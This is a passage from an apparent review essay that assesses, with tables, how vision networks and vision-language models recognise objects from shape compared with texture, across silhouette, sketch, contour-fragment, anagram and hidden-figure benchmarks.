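The human score of 96% probably overstates people's preference for shape. Burgert and colleagues point out that the icons on the response screen were silhouettes, which may have encouraged people to match shapes when they were unsure. The textures were also hard to identify. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape in some images and the texture in others, the participants' agreement was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Someone who cannot tell what a texture belongs to can only answer with the shape.

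Kim and colleagues' alternative shows each cue separately. It uses ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. For each cue, a model scores 1 if it ranks the correct label first among all labels, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. Its texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the two scores. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older images.

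That result is near-even partly because the researchers chose categories whose cues were easy to recognise. The separate scores are more informative. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny misleading changes to its images, greatly raised shape preference on the older images but did not improve the use of either cue on the new ones. The apparent gain resembles model C's in the table above.

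### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weaken one cue in a normal photograph and measure how much accuracy remains, rather than putting cues in conflict. Their experiment used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. Twenty people saw each photograph in only one version, for 200 milliseconds, and the models classified the same versions.

The researchers cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape. Using a 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, the form of individual parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. The table gives each viewer's accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of that viewer's accuracy on the originals.

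| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the 6-by-6 shuffle than from smoothing. But by the researchers' own measurements, the shuffle leaves only 18% of the shape, while this kind of smoothing leaves about half of the texture. Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet. The larger loss may therefore come from greater damage to the picture, so the experiment cannot establish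 which cue matters more to the network.

The same table contains evidence that the older network did depend on texture. Smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth and lowered people's by only 2%. Better training reduced the network's loss to 13%, and CLIP lost 5%, which fits the finding that reliance on texture varies with training. The experiment included CLIP as an image encoder but no complete VLM.

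Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, even though each bottle has a recognisable form. Under Burgert and colleagues' definitions, the form of each bottle would count as local shape. A network that labels an image "bottle" because it detects small bottle-shaped pieces is therefore biased towards texture on the first definition and towards local shape on the second. Under either definition, the network may make little use of how the pieces fit together.

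The cue a network needs also depends on the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on medical images, removing colour hurt performance most on many of the datasets. With aerial and satellite images, reducing texture hurt performance much more than it did with everyday photographs. This makes sense if a field or a housing estate is easier to identify by its pattern than by its outline.

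### Preference and ability

A model may be able to recognise a cue that it does not follow. When Gavrikov and colleagues asked VLMs to identify the texture, the models gave more texture answers with little loss of accuracy, so they must have been able to recognise some textures they had not reported before.

A strong preference for shape over texture, known as shape bias, is poor evidence that a network recognises shape well. Doshi and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs still often based its decisions on small, textured fragments of the object. Across their 86 networks, shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in scores on their test of rearranged pieces. Lu and colleagues found that a network trained on repainted photographs still grouped pictures by their scenery rather than by the large, familiar shape the scenery was arranged to form.

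The cue-conflict results support a modest version of the premise that VLMs lean on appearance. Texture sways VLMs from 2023 and 2024 more than it sways people, but most of those models still chose shape more often than texture. Shape bias does not measure whether a model can use structure alone, which it must do to read a plain diagram.

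## Recognition when colour and texture are removed or replaced

A silhouette or a plain diagram contains no misleading texture, but it also gives a model less information. Researchers test VLMs by removing colour and texture from a picture, or replacing them while keeping the shape, and comparing the scores. Some models score close to zero on such tests and others are nearly perfect, and much of the difference comes from differences in the tasks.

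### Colour pictures against silhouettes

In April 2026, Baranwal and colleagues compared the performance of 26 VLMs, seven proprietary and 19 with downloadable weights, on colour pictures and silhouettes. They used five existing image collections and a new one of 1,160 Pokémon, cartoon creatures whose television series challenged viewers to name them from their outlines.

The researchers showed each model an object in full colour and as a silhouette, and shrank the silhouette to at most 200 pixels on the longer side. An answer counted only if it matched the expected name exactly, so synonyms scored nothing. The table gives the average scores of 16 of the open models. Its last column is the silhouette score divided by the colour score.

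| Pictures | Kinds of object | Colour (%) | Silhouette (%) | Drop (points) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and animals (ImageNet-S) | 100 | 41.4 | 6.2 | 35.3 | 15% |
| Common objects, some partly hidden (PASCAL VOC) | 20 | 64.2 | 44.9 | 19.3 | 70% |
| Objects with intricate outlines (DIS5K) | 125 | 39.8 | 26.3 | 13.5 | 66% |
| Bird species (CUB-200) | 200 | 10.5 | 0.7 | 9.8 | 7% |
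| Pokémon | 1,160 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 25% |
| Thin objects (ThinObject5K) | 193 | 47.5 | 46.5 | 0.9 | 98% |

Baranwal and colleagues call the loss a "Texture Bias Cliff". They argue that the failure is architectural because it affects all architectures and persists in larger models.

### Why the size of the drop misleads

A score cannot fall by more than its starting value. The open models lost fewer points on birds than on objects with intricate outlines, but only because they could name so few birds to begin with. They kept 7% of their accuracy on the birds and 66% on the intricate objects. A fairer measure is

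$$\text{share of accuracy kept} = \frac{\text{accuracy on silhouettes}}{\text{accuracy on colour pictures}}.$$

On the Pokémon, this measure separates models that the drop would rank misleadingly:

| Model | Colour (%) | Silhouette (%) | Drop (points) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.59 | 27.41 | 0.2 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.09 | 53.10 | 12.0 | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.97 | 49.48 | 29.5 | 63% |
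| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.24 | 30.00 | 47.2 | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.19 | 23.02 | 55.2 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 13.36 | 3.10 | 10.3 | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.31 | 8.53 | 40.8 | 17% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 46.90 | 7.93 | 39.0 | 17% |

Qwen3-VL 4B lost fewer points of accuracy than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but because it started much lower, it kept 23% of its original accuracy while Sonnet kept 82%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the easiest pair to compare because they started within a point of each other, and GPT-4.1 kept more than twice as much of its accuracy as Gemini did.

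The share of accuracy that a model keeps in silhouette can also mislead. InternVL2 1B named about one Pokémon in colour and three in silhouette, so it "kept" nearly 300% of its accuracy. The ratio also doesn't show whether a model named the same creatures both times. A better measure would take only the objects that a model named in colour and count how many it also named in silhouette.

Claude Haiku 4.5's two scores were also nearly equal when Baranwal and colleagues accepted the wrong form of the right species (35.8% in colour and 35.9% in silhouette), and when they accepted any member of the same evolutionary family (42.1% and 41.9%). Agreement this close might be real, but mixing up the two sets of pictures would also produce it, so the result needs particular care.

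### Is the failure architectural?

The argument that size doesn't help rests on a graph of silhouette accuracy for the 19 open models, which have between 1 billion and 26 billion parameters. None of them named more than 3.1% of the Pokémon silhouettes, but none named more than 13.4% of the colour pictures either, and most named fewer than 5%. A model that doesn't know a Pokémon's name cannot give it from an outline, however well it sees the shape. The graph is flat mainly because all the scores are near zero. It also leaves out larger open models and cannot include the proprietary ones, whose silhouette scores ranged from 8% to 53%.

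It is also unclear whether people would do better. Baranwal and colleagues report that dedicated fans can name about 70% of first-generation Pokémon from silhouettes and very few later ones, but they don't explain how this was measured. The first generation makes up 19.6% of the set, so fans who named 70% of those and at most 9% of the rest would score between 14% and 21% overall. Five of the seven proprietary models scored higher than that.

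The scores for separate generations cannot settle the question, because some of them are inconsistent with the reported totals. LLaVA 1.5 7B is reported to have named 18.5% of the first generation in colour, which would give it at least 3.6% on the whole set, but its reported total is 1.0%.

Some silhouettes may be impossible for anyone to name. No model identified a single silhouette for 137 of the 200 bird species, including the blue jay and the indigo bunting. Baranwal and colleagues argue that such classes are not ambiguous because models often name them in colour, but this shows only that the colour pictures are unambiguous. The models' most frequent confusion was between Plusle and Minun, two Pokémon that differ only in small details of the ears or tail, and the researchers say this difference disappears in the silhouettes. People also cannot name some silhouettes of ordinary objects.

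Requiring an exact match probably widens the gap. A model that answers "dog" when shown a dog's outline gets no credit if the expected answer is "Walker hound". In colour, the markings can help it choose a breed. When the researchers accepted any Pokémon from the right evolutionary family, GPT-4.1 kept 74% of its accuracy instead of 63%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 39% instead of 29%.

The researchers say that the 200-pixel limit may have caused some of the errors. In a model like Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a square picture of that size becomes only about 50 visual tokens. The open models received the colour pictures at this size too, but shrinking a picture preserves its colours better than it preserves a small notch in an outline.

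The results for thin objects are the hardest to reconcile with a general inability to use shape. The open models named 46.5% of the thin objects' silhouettes, almost as many as in colour. Baranwal and colleagues explain that wires, poles and combs have little surface texture to lose. That explains the small drop well, but the models must still have used shape to name the objects, because the silhouettes contained nothing else.

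A later experiment bears more directly on architecture. Vadaei and colleagues took 600 photographs in 100 categories and kept only each object's rim, dark regions and some inner edges, in black on grey. The results lie somewhere between silhouettes and line drawings. Three of the image encoders they tested are transformers of the same basic size and patch width but differ in their training. When choosing among 1,000 labels, they performed as follows:

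| Encoder | Training | Photographs (%) | Shape only (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 89.7 | 31.8 | 35% |
| CLIP-B/16 | Pictures with captions | 80.7 | 40.8 | 51% |
| SigLIP2-B/16 | Pictures with captions, newer method | 91.0 | 65.1 | 72% |

The encoders also differ in how much training data they had and how they produce a label, so this is not a controlled comparison. But one version does twice as well as another, which we would not expect if their shared design caused the failure.

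The same experiment again shows that a model can prefer shape more strongly without recognising it better. Training a ResNet-50 on repainted photographs greatly raises its shape bias, but the version trained this way correctly identified 21.3% of the isolated shapes, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

In *O3SLM*, Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) study hand-drawn sketches and also blame VLMs' difficulties on training. They argue that the main obstacle was the lack of a large dataset combining sketches, photographs and written instructions, so they built one and trained a VLM on it.

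Baranwal and colleagues found that many VLMs name far fewer objects from small silhouettes than from colour pictures, especially when the names are specific, but their results don't establish that the models' design is the reason.

### Matching a shape under a new surface

Naming a silhouette requires vocabulary as well as vision. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025) instead asked models to match shapes, which doesn't require naming them. Each picture in their LAS&T dataset has four panels, and the model must say which of the last three contains the same shape as the first. Each test used 500 pictures, and random guessing would score about 33%.

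Most of the shapes are abstract. A program made them by taking one colour channel of a photograph, splitting it into light and dark areas at a random threshold, and keeping a connected region. The result might be a patch of rust, part of a shadow or a piece of a tree. A second set has familiar shapes, such as the outlines of people, cars and cats. The researchers then varied the surface of both the shape and its background, and sometimes rotated the shape.

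| Shape and change | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, white on black, not rotated | 99% | 97% | 97% | 94% |
| Abstract, white on black, rotated | 97% | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| Abstract, new textures, not rotated | 89% | 73% | 68% | 67% |
| Abstract, new textures, rotated | 79% | 63% | 55% | 61% |
| Familiar, new textures, rotated | 91% | 79% | 71% | 63% |

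People scored 100% on all of these tests, and so did a simpler network that the researchers trained for the task.

The top row is a weak test because the matching panels look almost the same. In the more informative second row, all eight VLMs in the study matched at least 90% of abstract, rotated shapes in plain black and white, so they could evidently use an outline without texture or a familiar name.

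New textures lowered scores much more than rotation did. With both changes together, the eight models scored between 55% and 79% on abstract shapes. With rotation and random plain colours instead of textures, they scored between 79% and 94%. Part of the difficulty is probably finding the shape, since a textured background contains many edges besides the shape's outline. Without rotation, scores ranged from 74% to 95% when the background was textured and the shape was plain black. Texturing the shape as well lowered them to between 67% and 89%.

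In this task, the models did well without texture but badly when irrelevant texture was present. This weakness is different from needing texture to recognise anything, and it matters more for a cluttered screenshot than for a clean diagram.

All eight models scored 2 to 19 points higher on familiar shapes than on abstract ones when texture and rotation both changed. Eppel and colleagues take this as a sign that VLMs rely on object categories and verbal descriptions. But they note that the familiar shapes are less complex, which could account for some of the gap.

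To test the idea about descriptions, they had a model describe each panel separately, then asked a model that saw only the descriptions to choose the match. On rotated abstract shapes with new textures, GPT-4o's score fell only from 79% to 77%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 58% to 68%. The descriptions therefore carried enough information to explain the models' performance, although Gemini's improvement suggests that comparing several panels at once was part of the problem.

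The models did better with solid objects. When only the material of a computer-generated object changed, seven VLMs matched between 88% and 98% of the objects. When the viewpoint and surroundings changed too, they scored between 69% and 88%, compared with 97% for people. On 130 photographs of real objects that had been painted, wrapped in paper or covered with materials such as sand and spices, the VLMs scored between 70% and 90%, and people scored 100%.

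These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Comparing the conditions is still useful because it separates the effect of losing texture from the effect of changing it.

### Sketches, tangrams and scenes made of lines

VLMs from 2024 could name simple pictures without surface detail. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports how GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro performed on 51 tests from clinics and psychology laboratories. On average, the models matched or beat healthy adults at straightforward recognition, including recognising ordinary objects from outlines and silhouettes. They did much worse when shapes overlapped or when they had to compare simple lines.

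Vocabulary may have helped the models here, since people sometimes recognise an object but can't think of its name. Even so, removing colour and texture doesn't always cause a steep fall in accuracy; it depends on the picture. In *GestaltBench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that 11 VLMs named 78% of animals in ordinary photographs but averaged only 19% across 12 harder kinds of picture, including animals reduced to sparse contours and words hidden in scenes.

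A model that can name a sketch may still be unable to locate its parts. In *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026) asked five open models questions such as where the handle of a cup was, and measured inside each model which patches of the picture it used most just before answering. The three most useful attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, often picked out the right region in a sketch, although no one had trained the models to locate parts in this way.

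In a pilot experiment, the researchers replaced photographs with greyscale versions and then with increasingly sparse sketches. The models became substantially worse at locating parts. Their attention stayed almost as concentrated as before, so it tended to land on the wrong place rather than spread across the picture.

The method also worked on sketches of whole scenes, where the task was to locate a particular object. This experiment is the closest of these to the human studies of line-drawn scenes, but people in those studies had to name the kind of scene. A model can find a tree without knowing what kind of scene it is in.

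Utintu and colleagues also found that a model can give a good answer about a sketch without using the sketch. They gave nine models an object's name and a shuffled list of its parts, and asked in what order a person had drawn them. The models' answers often resembled the usual human order. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with an average score of 0.89 out of 1 on one measure of agreement. But tests with the sketch blanked, left out or replaced with the wrong one showed that the order came from the language model. Tests of recognition from sketches need the same control, because the question alone can reveal much of the answer.

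Rough drawing does not seem to be a serious obstacle in itself. *SketchJudge* (2026) tested how well models grade students' diagrams. GPT-5 was 78.2% accurate on hand-drawn diagrams and 79.1% on electronic ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 77.2% and 79.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about a point better on the hand-drawn ones. Both kinds of diagram consist mainly of lines and labels, so comparing them tests the effect of neatness, not of removing colour or texture.

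Tangrams are figures made from seven flat geometric pieces, and they have no single correct name. *Perception of Ambiguous Tangram Shapes by Vision-Language Models* (de Graaf, 2026) compared three open models' descriptions of 20 figures with the most common theme in people's descriptions. BLIP-2 and Qwen3-VL 8B each matched that theme for nine of the ten figures that looked like people, and LLaVA 1.6 matched it for five. On the ten abstract figures, LLaVA matched it once and the others never did. For example, all three models gave a dog-related answer for a figure that people usually called a turtle.

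The contrast between the human-like and abstract figures is less striking than it looks, because a model could have scored full marks on all ten human-like figures by answering "person" every time. De Graaf chose the abstract figures because people described them in many different ways, which makes the most common description hard to match. Altering the pictures gave more useful results. Filling in the lines between the pieces to make a solid silhouette had little effect on the answers for upright figures, but all three models often changed their answers when a figure was rotated.

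### Models from the second half of 2026

Vadaei and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on their isolated shapes. They showed the models 498 objects, first as photographs and then as shapes without the original surface, and had them choose each object's name from ten options.

| Model | Photographs (%) | Shape only (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8 | 79.6 | 81% |
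| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.4 | 92.4 | 93% |

Guessing would give 10% in either condition. Subtracting that from every score lowers the shares only slightly, to 79% and 92%. The researchers ran both models at low reasoning settings, so they may be able to score higher.

Results on the earlier silhouettes were much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash named 84.6% of the ImageNet-S objects in colour and 17.1% in silhouette, keeping 20% of its accuracy. Progress between the two Gemini models is only one possible reason for the difference. Both experiments took their object outlines from the same collection, but the newer pictures include some inner edges, and with a list of ten options the model doesn't have to find the exact name. Running the newer models on the older silhouettes, with and without a list, would show how much each change matters.

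Even with ten options to choose from, GPT-6 Luna got about one shape in five wrong, and Gemini 3.8 Flash about one in 13. Vadaei and colleagues did not ask people to name the same isolated shapes, so it is unclear whether either model does worse than people would.

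## Seeing a whole shape when its parts or contents mislead

A model can sometimes name a silhouette from one distinctive part, such as a teapot's spout. Silhouettes are therefore a weak test of whether the model has registered an object's configuration, meaning how its parts are arranged.

To test whether networks detect changes in a shape's configuration, Nicholas Baker and James Elder cut silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves. Doshi and colleagues point out that this does little to a symmetrical shape, and that a black-and-white silhouette can hide subtle differences in arrangement. Newer tests make the individual pieces uninformative or misleading, so a viewer has to combine them.

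### Outlines broken into fragments

People can join separate fragments into one continuous outline, for example when railings hide parts of a bicycle. This ability is called contour integration, and people needed it to recognise Biederman's drawings with gaps in their lines. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 50 people and 1,038 neural networks recognise objects as the outline gets sparser.

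The pictures showed 48 objects from 12 categories, such as boots, bananas and sewing machines. Half of the participants saw short line segments laid along the contours, and the other half saw spots, which mark where a contour runs but not its direction. The sparsest pictures had 12% of the segments or spots that would fit without overlapping. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds and was followed by a mask. Participants then chose one of the 12 categories, so guessing would be correct about 8% of the time.

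The researchers scored the networks in two ways. They first translated each network's usual labels into the 12 categories, with no further training. They then used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal features to test what can be read from them. For each level of fragmentation, the probe learned from 120 other fragmented pictures. The researchers summarised the results with curves of the form

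$$\text{accuracy} = a \ln x + b,$$

where $x$ is the percentage of fragments present. The curves give these approximate accuracies:

| Viewer | 12% of fragments | 35% of fragments | All fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 52% | 83% |
| Networks, usual labels | 7% | 11% | 15% |
| Networks, linear probe | 25% | 35% | 44% |

Most networks were thus close to chance when they had to use their own labels. Lonnqvist and colleagues write that even with a probe, networks were barely above chance at 35% of the fragments, but accuracy at that point on their curve is about four times chance. The networks' features evidently held some information about the fragmented objects that was missing from their usual labels.

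Networks trained on more pictures did better. The correlation between accuracy with a probe and training set size was 0.81, compared with 0.33 for computation per picture, and the type of architecture mattered little. The best network averaged 55% over all the pictures, including intact drawings and colour photographs, and people averaged 59%. However, the researchers had trained about half of the networks themselves, some on only about 500 pictures. Networks with so little training would do badly on almost any recognition test, so including them strengthens the correlation. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence about how more data would affect a model already trained on billions of pictures.

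People and networks both did better with segments than with spots. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference integration bias, and found it was larger in networks that recognised more objects overall. Part of that relationship is arithmetic, since a network near chance on both kinds of picture cannot show a large difference. A training experiment gives better evidence. When the researchers added fragmented pictures to a small network's training, its integration bias and shape bias both rose, and its shape bias exceeded that of a network trained on repainted photographs. Adding intact contour drawings had little effect. The networks that got better at fragments also became slightly worse at colour photographs.

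GPT-4o was the only complete VLM in the study. The May 2024 version received the same instructions as the participants and came close to their accuracy, well ahead of every other model tested without a probe. Participants saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so their accuracy reflects what people see at a glance.

The same team described the experiment less favourably in a later conference abstract, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that all the networks fell far below people on fragmented pictures, and that contour integration seemed independent of a network's general ability to recognise objects. The abstract does not mention GPT-4o. The claim of independence is hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper, which reported a correlation of 0.67 between integration bias and accuracy on ordinary photographs in a subset of 50 networks.

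### Two animals from the same pieces

Someone might recognise a fragmented boot from a few pieces around the heel. Visual anagrams make it harder to identify an object from a few pieces because the same pieces form two different images, such as a wolf and an elephant made from the same 16 squares.

Doshi and colleagues made the pairs with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, the generator estimated how to make the picture look more like a wolf and how to make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant. The program combined the two estimates and repeated this until the same squares formed a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

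The configural shape score is

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with both animals named correctly}}{\text{total number of pairs}}.$$

With nine possible animals, random guessing would succeed on one pair in 81, or about 1.2%. A model that ignores the order of the pieces gives the same answer to both pictures and scores zero. Unlike shape bias, the score does not rise just because a model gets worse at recognising texture.

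The researchers tested 86 vision networks on 72 pairs. The scores of six of them show the range:

| Network | Training | CSS |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Pictures with captions | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures without labels | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 16.7% |
| BagNet-33 | Labelled photographs | 5.5% |

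The best networks scored nearly as well as people who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds and chose from nine icons. SigLIP ViT-B/16 and the ordinary ViT-B/16 have the same basic design and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet photographs (75% and 76%), but SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagrams. A network can therefore classify photographs well without using configuration much.

A network might also solve an anagram from small details that appear where two squares meet. BagNet-33 is a test of this because its features come from regions at most 33 pixels wide. It classifies 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly but solved only about four of the 72 anagrams, so these details are probably not enough. Each square is 64 pixels wide, though, and a network that combines two or three neighbouring squares might still recognise a head without using the whole animal.

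To find out why DINOv2 does well, Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches could exchange information in its middle layers. The score fell sharply when each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away, but barely changed when each could draw only on more distant ones. The ordinary ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches.

EVA-CLIP's internal features show a related change. The features of two pictures were most alike in early layers if the pictures contained the same squares, but in later layers if they showed the same animal. ResNet-50's features never changed in this way. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) also reports that high-scoring networks preserve the positions of patches into their deeper layers, while the features of each patch take in information from distant parts of the picture.

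### Words and animals hidden in scenes

Finding a shape made from unrelated objects is a harder task than the anagram, whose misleading pieces at least belong to an animal. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, 2024) introduced IllusionBench, a test in which the elements of a scene, such as a medieval village, together form an object or a logo. Most of the VLMs tested found between 10% and 30% of the shapes, and nearly all were better at naming the scene. Human annotators found about 96% of the shapes, but the paper advises against comparing this directly with the models' scores because the annotators had seen worked examples.

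GestaltBench, the test by Pu and colleagues, includes hidden words, phrases and animals as well as nine other kinds of picture. The 11 VLMs averaged 18.68% across the 12 kinds, and the best, GLM-5V-Turbo, averaged 29.69%. Seven people averaged 66.43% on a sample of 120 pictures. The averages conceal very large differences:

| Picture | Best VLM | Its score (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in sparse black and white | GLM-5V-Turbo | 88.24 | 71.43 |
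| Mirrored text | GLM-5V-Turbo | 78.50 | 37.14 |
| Phrases split between letters and their shadow | Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.50 | 77.14 |
| Chinese text with strokes missing | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.10 | 62.86 |
| Animals drawn with text characters | GPT-4o | 47.35 | 68.57 |
| Figures in coloured dots | GPT-5.1 | 46.55 | 65.71 |
| Phrases hidden in scenes | Llama 4 Maverick, LLaVA-Next | 17.54 | 88.57 |
| Words hidden in scenes | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.38 | 82.86 |
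| Abstract portraits | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.93 | 57.14 |
| Fused Chinese characters, harder set | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.69 | 42.86 |
| Animals hidden in scenes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.03 | 80.00 |
| Fused Chinese characters, easier set | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 62.86 |

The best VLM scored higher than people on four kinds of picture, but which VLM was best varied by kind. The average correlation between models' ranks on different kinds was only 0.16, which makes it doubtful that GestaltBench measures a single ability to see wholes. Reading ability also affects the average score, because seven of the kinds ask only for words or phrases. GPT-4o read all 107 mirrored English sentences but none of the 107 mirrored Chinese phrases.

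The two kinds of altered animal photograph are the most informative. The researchers made the sparse black-and-white pictures by raising the contrast, turning each pixel black or white, and deleting some of the remaining marks. All 11 VLMs named more than half of these animals. Pu and colleagues suggest that removing texture made the shapes easier to isolate. In the other version, text characters of varying density form the animal, and GLM-5V-Turbo's score dropped from 88.24% to zero. It described one cow as a portrait of a person with long hair. As in Eppel and colleagues' matching tests, irrelevant detail seems to cause more of the difficulty than missing texture does.

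The human score for the black-and-white animals comes from only about 35 answers, so its standard error is about 8 percentage points before allowing for the choice of pictures. The VLMs saw 306 pictures. It is safer to conclude that the best VLMs do at least as well as people on this task than to put a figure on their lead. Screeners also kept only about 40% of each set of altered animals, removing pictures that people could not recognise or that had visual defects. This screening suits a test of whether models see what people see, but it raises the human scores.

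### Failing to see or failing to mention

A VLM scores zero if it accurately describes a park bench under cherry trees but doesn't report that the ornaments on the bench spell "Faith". It may have missed the word, or it may have recognised it but described the trees instead. This ambiguity would be a serious problem if the prompt only asked for a description, and the main text of the GestaltBench paper says that the models received no task-specific hints.

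The prompts in the paper's appendix are much more direct. For a hidden word, the prompt tells the model that elements of the scene form letters and to look as if from a distance, then asks which English word is in the image before asking for a detailed description. The example answers come from these prompts. If the researchers used them throughout, a model that saw the word would probably have reported it.

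A smaller comparison supports this reading. Three VLMs answered the same 60 questions as two of the participants and were scored the same way. Qwen3.7-Plus got 30.00% right, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.33% and GPT-5.5 18.33%, all within about three points of their averages on the full benchmark. The two participants averaged 66.67%. Selective reporting by the models therefore seems to explain little of the overall gap. It may matter more for the portraits, where a model that declines to name a real person gets the same score as one that cannot recognise the face.

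### A shape wiped in a fogged mirror

Semantic Apertures, the test from which Vadaei and colleagues took their isolated shapes, uses pictures of a fogged mirror. In each picture, clear areas form one of these shapes, as if someone had wiped the shape of a guitar in the steam, and part of an unrelated scene is visible through them. The viewer has to name the object whose shape the clear areas form.

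The researchers combined each of their 600 objects with two mirrors, four scenes and three amounts of cleared glass, which gives 14,400 pictures. At each point $u$ of the mirror, the share of the scene that shows through is

$$T(u) = 0.006 + A(u)\,(0.52 - 0.006),$$

where $A(u)$ is 1 inside the shape and 0 outside it, with intermediate values at the softened edge. The clear areas therefore transmit 52% of the scene and the fogged glass 0.6%. All the pictures have the same heavy fog.

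Eight image encoders, choosing among 1,000 labels, named between 12% and 65% of the isolated shapes but only 0.2% to 23% of the objects in the finished pictures. To locate the loss, the researchers built up one picture of each object in stages. Three encoders scored as follows:

| Stage | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT-B/16 (%) | ConvNeXt-B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated shape | 35.8 | 34.8 | 45.3 |
| Shape moved to its place in the mirror | 33.2 | 31.3 | 41.2 |
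| Heavy fog, plain grey instead of a scene | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Heavy fog, photographic scene | 3.5 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Mirror frame and surroundings added | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

Accuracy had already fallen sharply before any misleading scene appeared, and it rose slightly when the scene replaced the grey. DINOv2's accuracy also fell at the fog stage, from 54.2% to 15.0%. These results show that conflict between the object and the scene was not the main cause of the drop. Adding fog also changed the shape's contrast and colour, so the results don't show which change was responsible.

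The scene had some effect of its own. With the fog held fixed, filling the shape with one uniform colour instead of a scene raised the accuracy of DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP2 by about 10 points each. Scrambling the scene so that nothing in it was recognisable did not clearly help these encoders. Variation in brightness within the shape may therefore have lowered their accuracy, whether or not it depicted anything. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B did worse with the uniform colour.

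Changing the scene also changed the answers, even with the fog held fixed. When an encoder was given the same shape with four different scenes, its answers differed in 38.5% to 73.0% of cases. But the encoders were unstable in general. Changing the fog's random pattern altered the answers in up to 42.7% of cases, and compressing the image did so in up to 38.2%.

### Whether the encoders use the shape at all

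Control pictures showed that the encoders did respond to the shape, despite their low accuracy. Vadaei and colleagues replaced the correct shape with no shape, a scrambled version of the same area, or the shape of a different kind of object. In all seven encoders tested, the correct label scored higher with the correct shape than with any of these replacements. In DINOv2, the correct shape raised the correct label by an average of 223 places out of 1,000 compared with the scrambled version. However, DINOv2 ranked the correct label first in only 6.7% of the pictures with the correct shape, and in none of the scrambled ones.

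Linear probes gave a similar result. A probe trained on DINOv2's features for isolated shapes identified 83.2% of new isolated shapes among 100 categories, where guessing would give 1%, but only 12.2% of objects in the fogged mirror. Adjusting for the average difference between the two sets of features raised accuracy on the fogged-mirror pictures to 24.6%, and a new probe trained directly on those pictures reached 36.4%. DINOv2's features therefore contain more information about the object than the first probe could use, because the fog and scene change how the features encode it.

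The probe that scored 36.4% may not have used the shape, since the researchers did not test it on their control pictures. They did test a second probe, trained differently, which identified 25.0% of objects from the correct shape and about 1% from scrambled shapes. When they inserted the shape of another kind of object, this probe named the inserted object 53.2% of the time and never the original one. These results are strong evidence that the second probe responds to the shape.

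The 53.2% is probably too high as a measure of general ability, because most of the inserted shapes came from photographs the probe had seen in training. This may also explain why the probe did better with another object's shape than with the test object's own. The mirrors and scenes were familiar too. In a small test of 32 objects with unfamiliar mirrors or scenes, the probe's accuracy was 12.5% with the correct shape, about 10 points higher than with scrambled shapes.

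### VLMs and people in front of the same mirror

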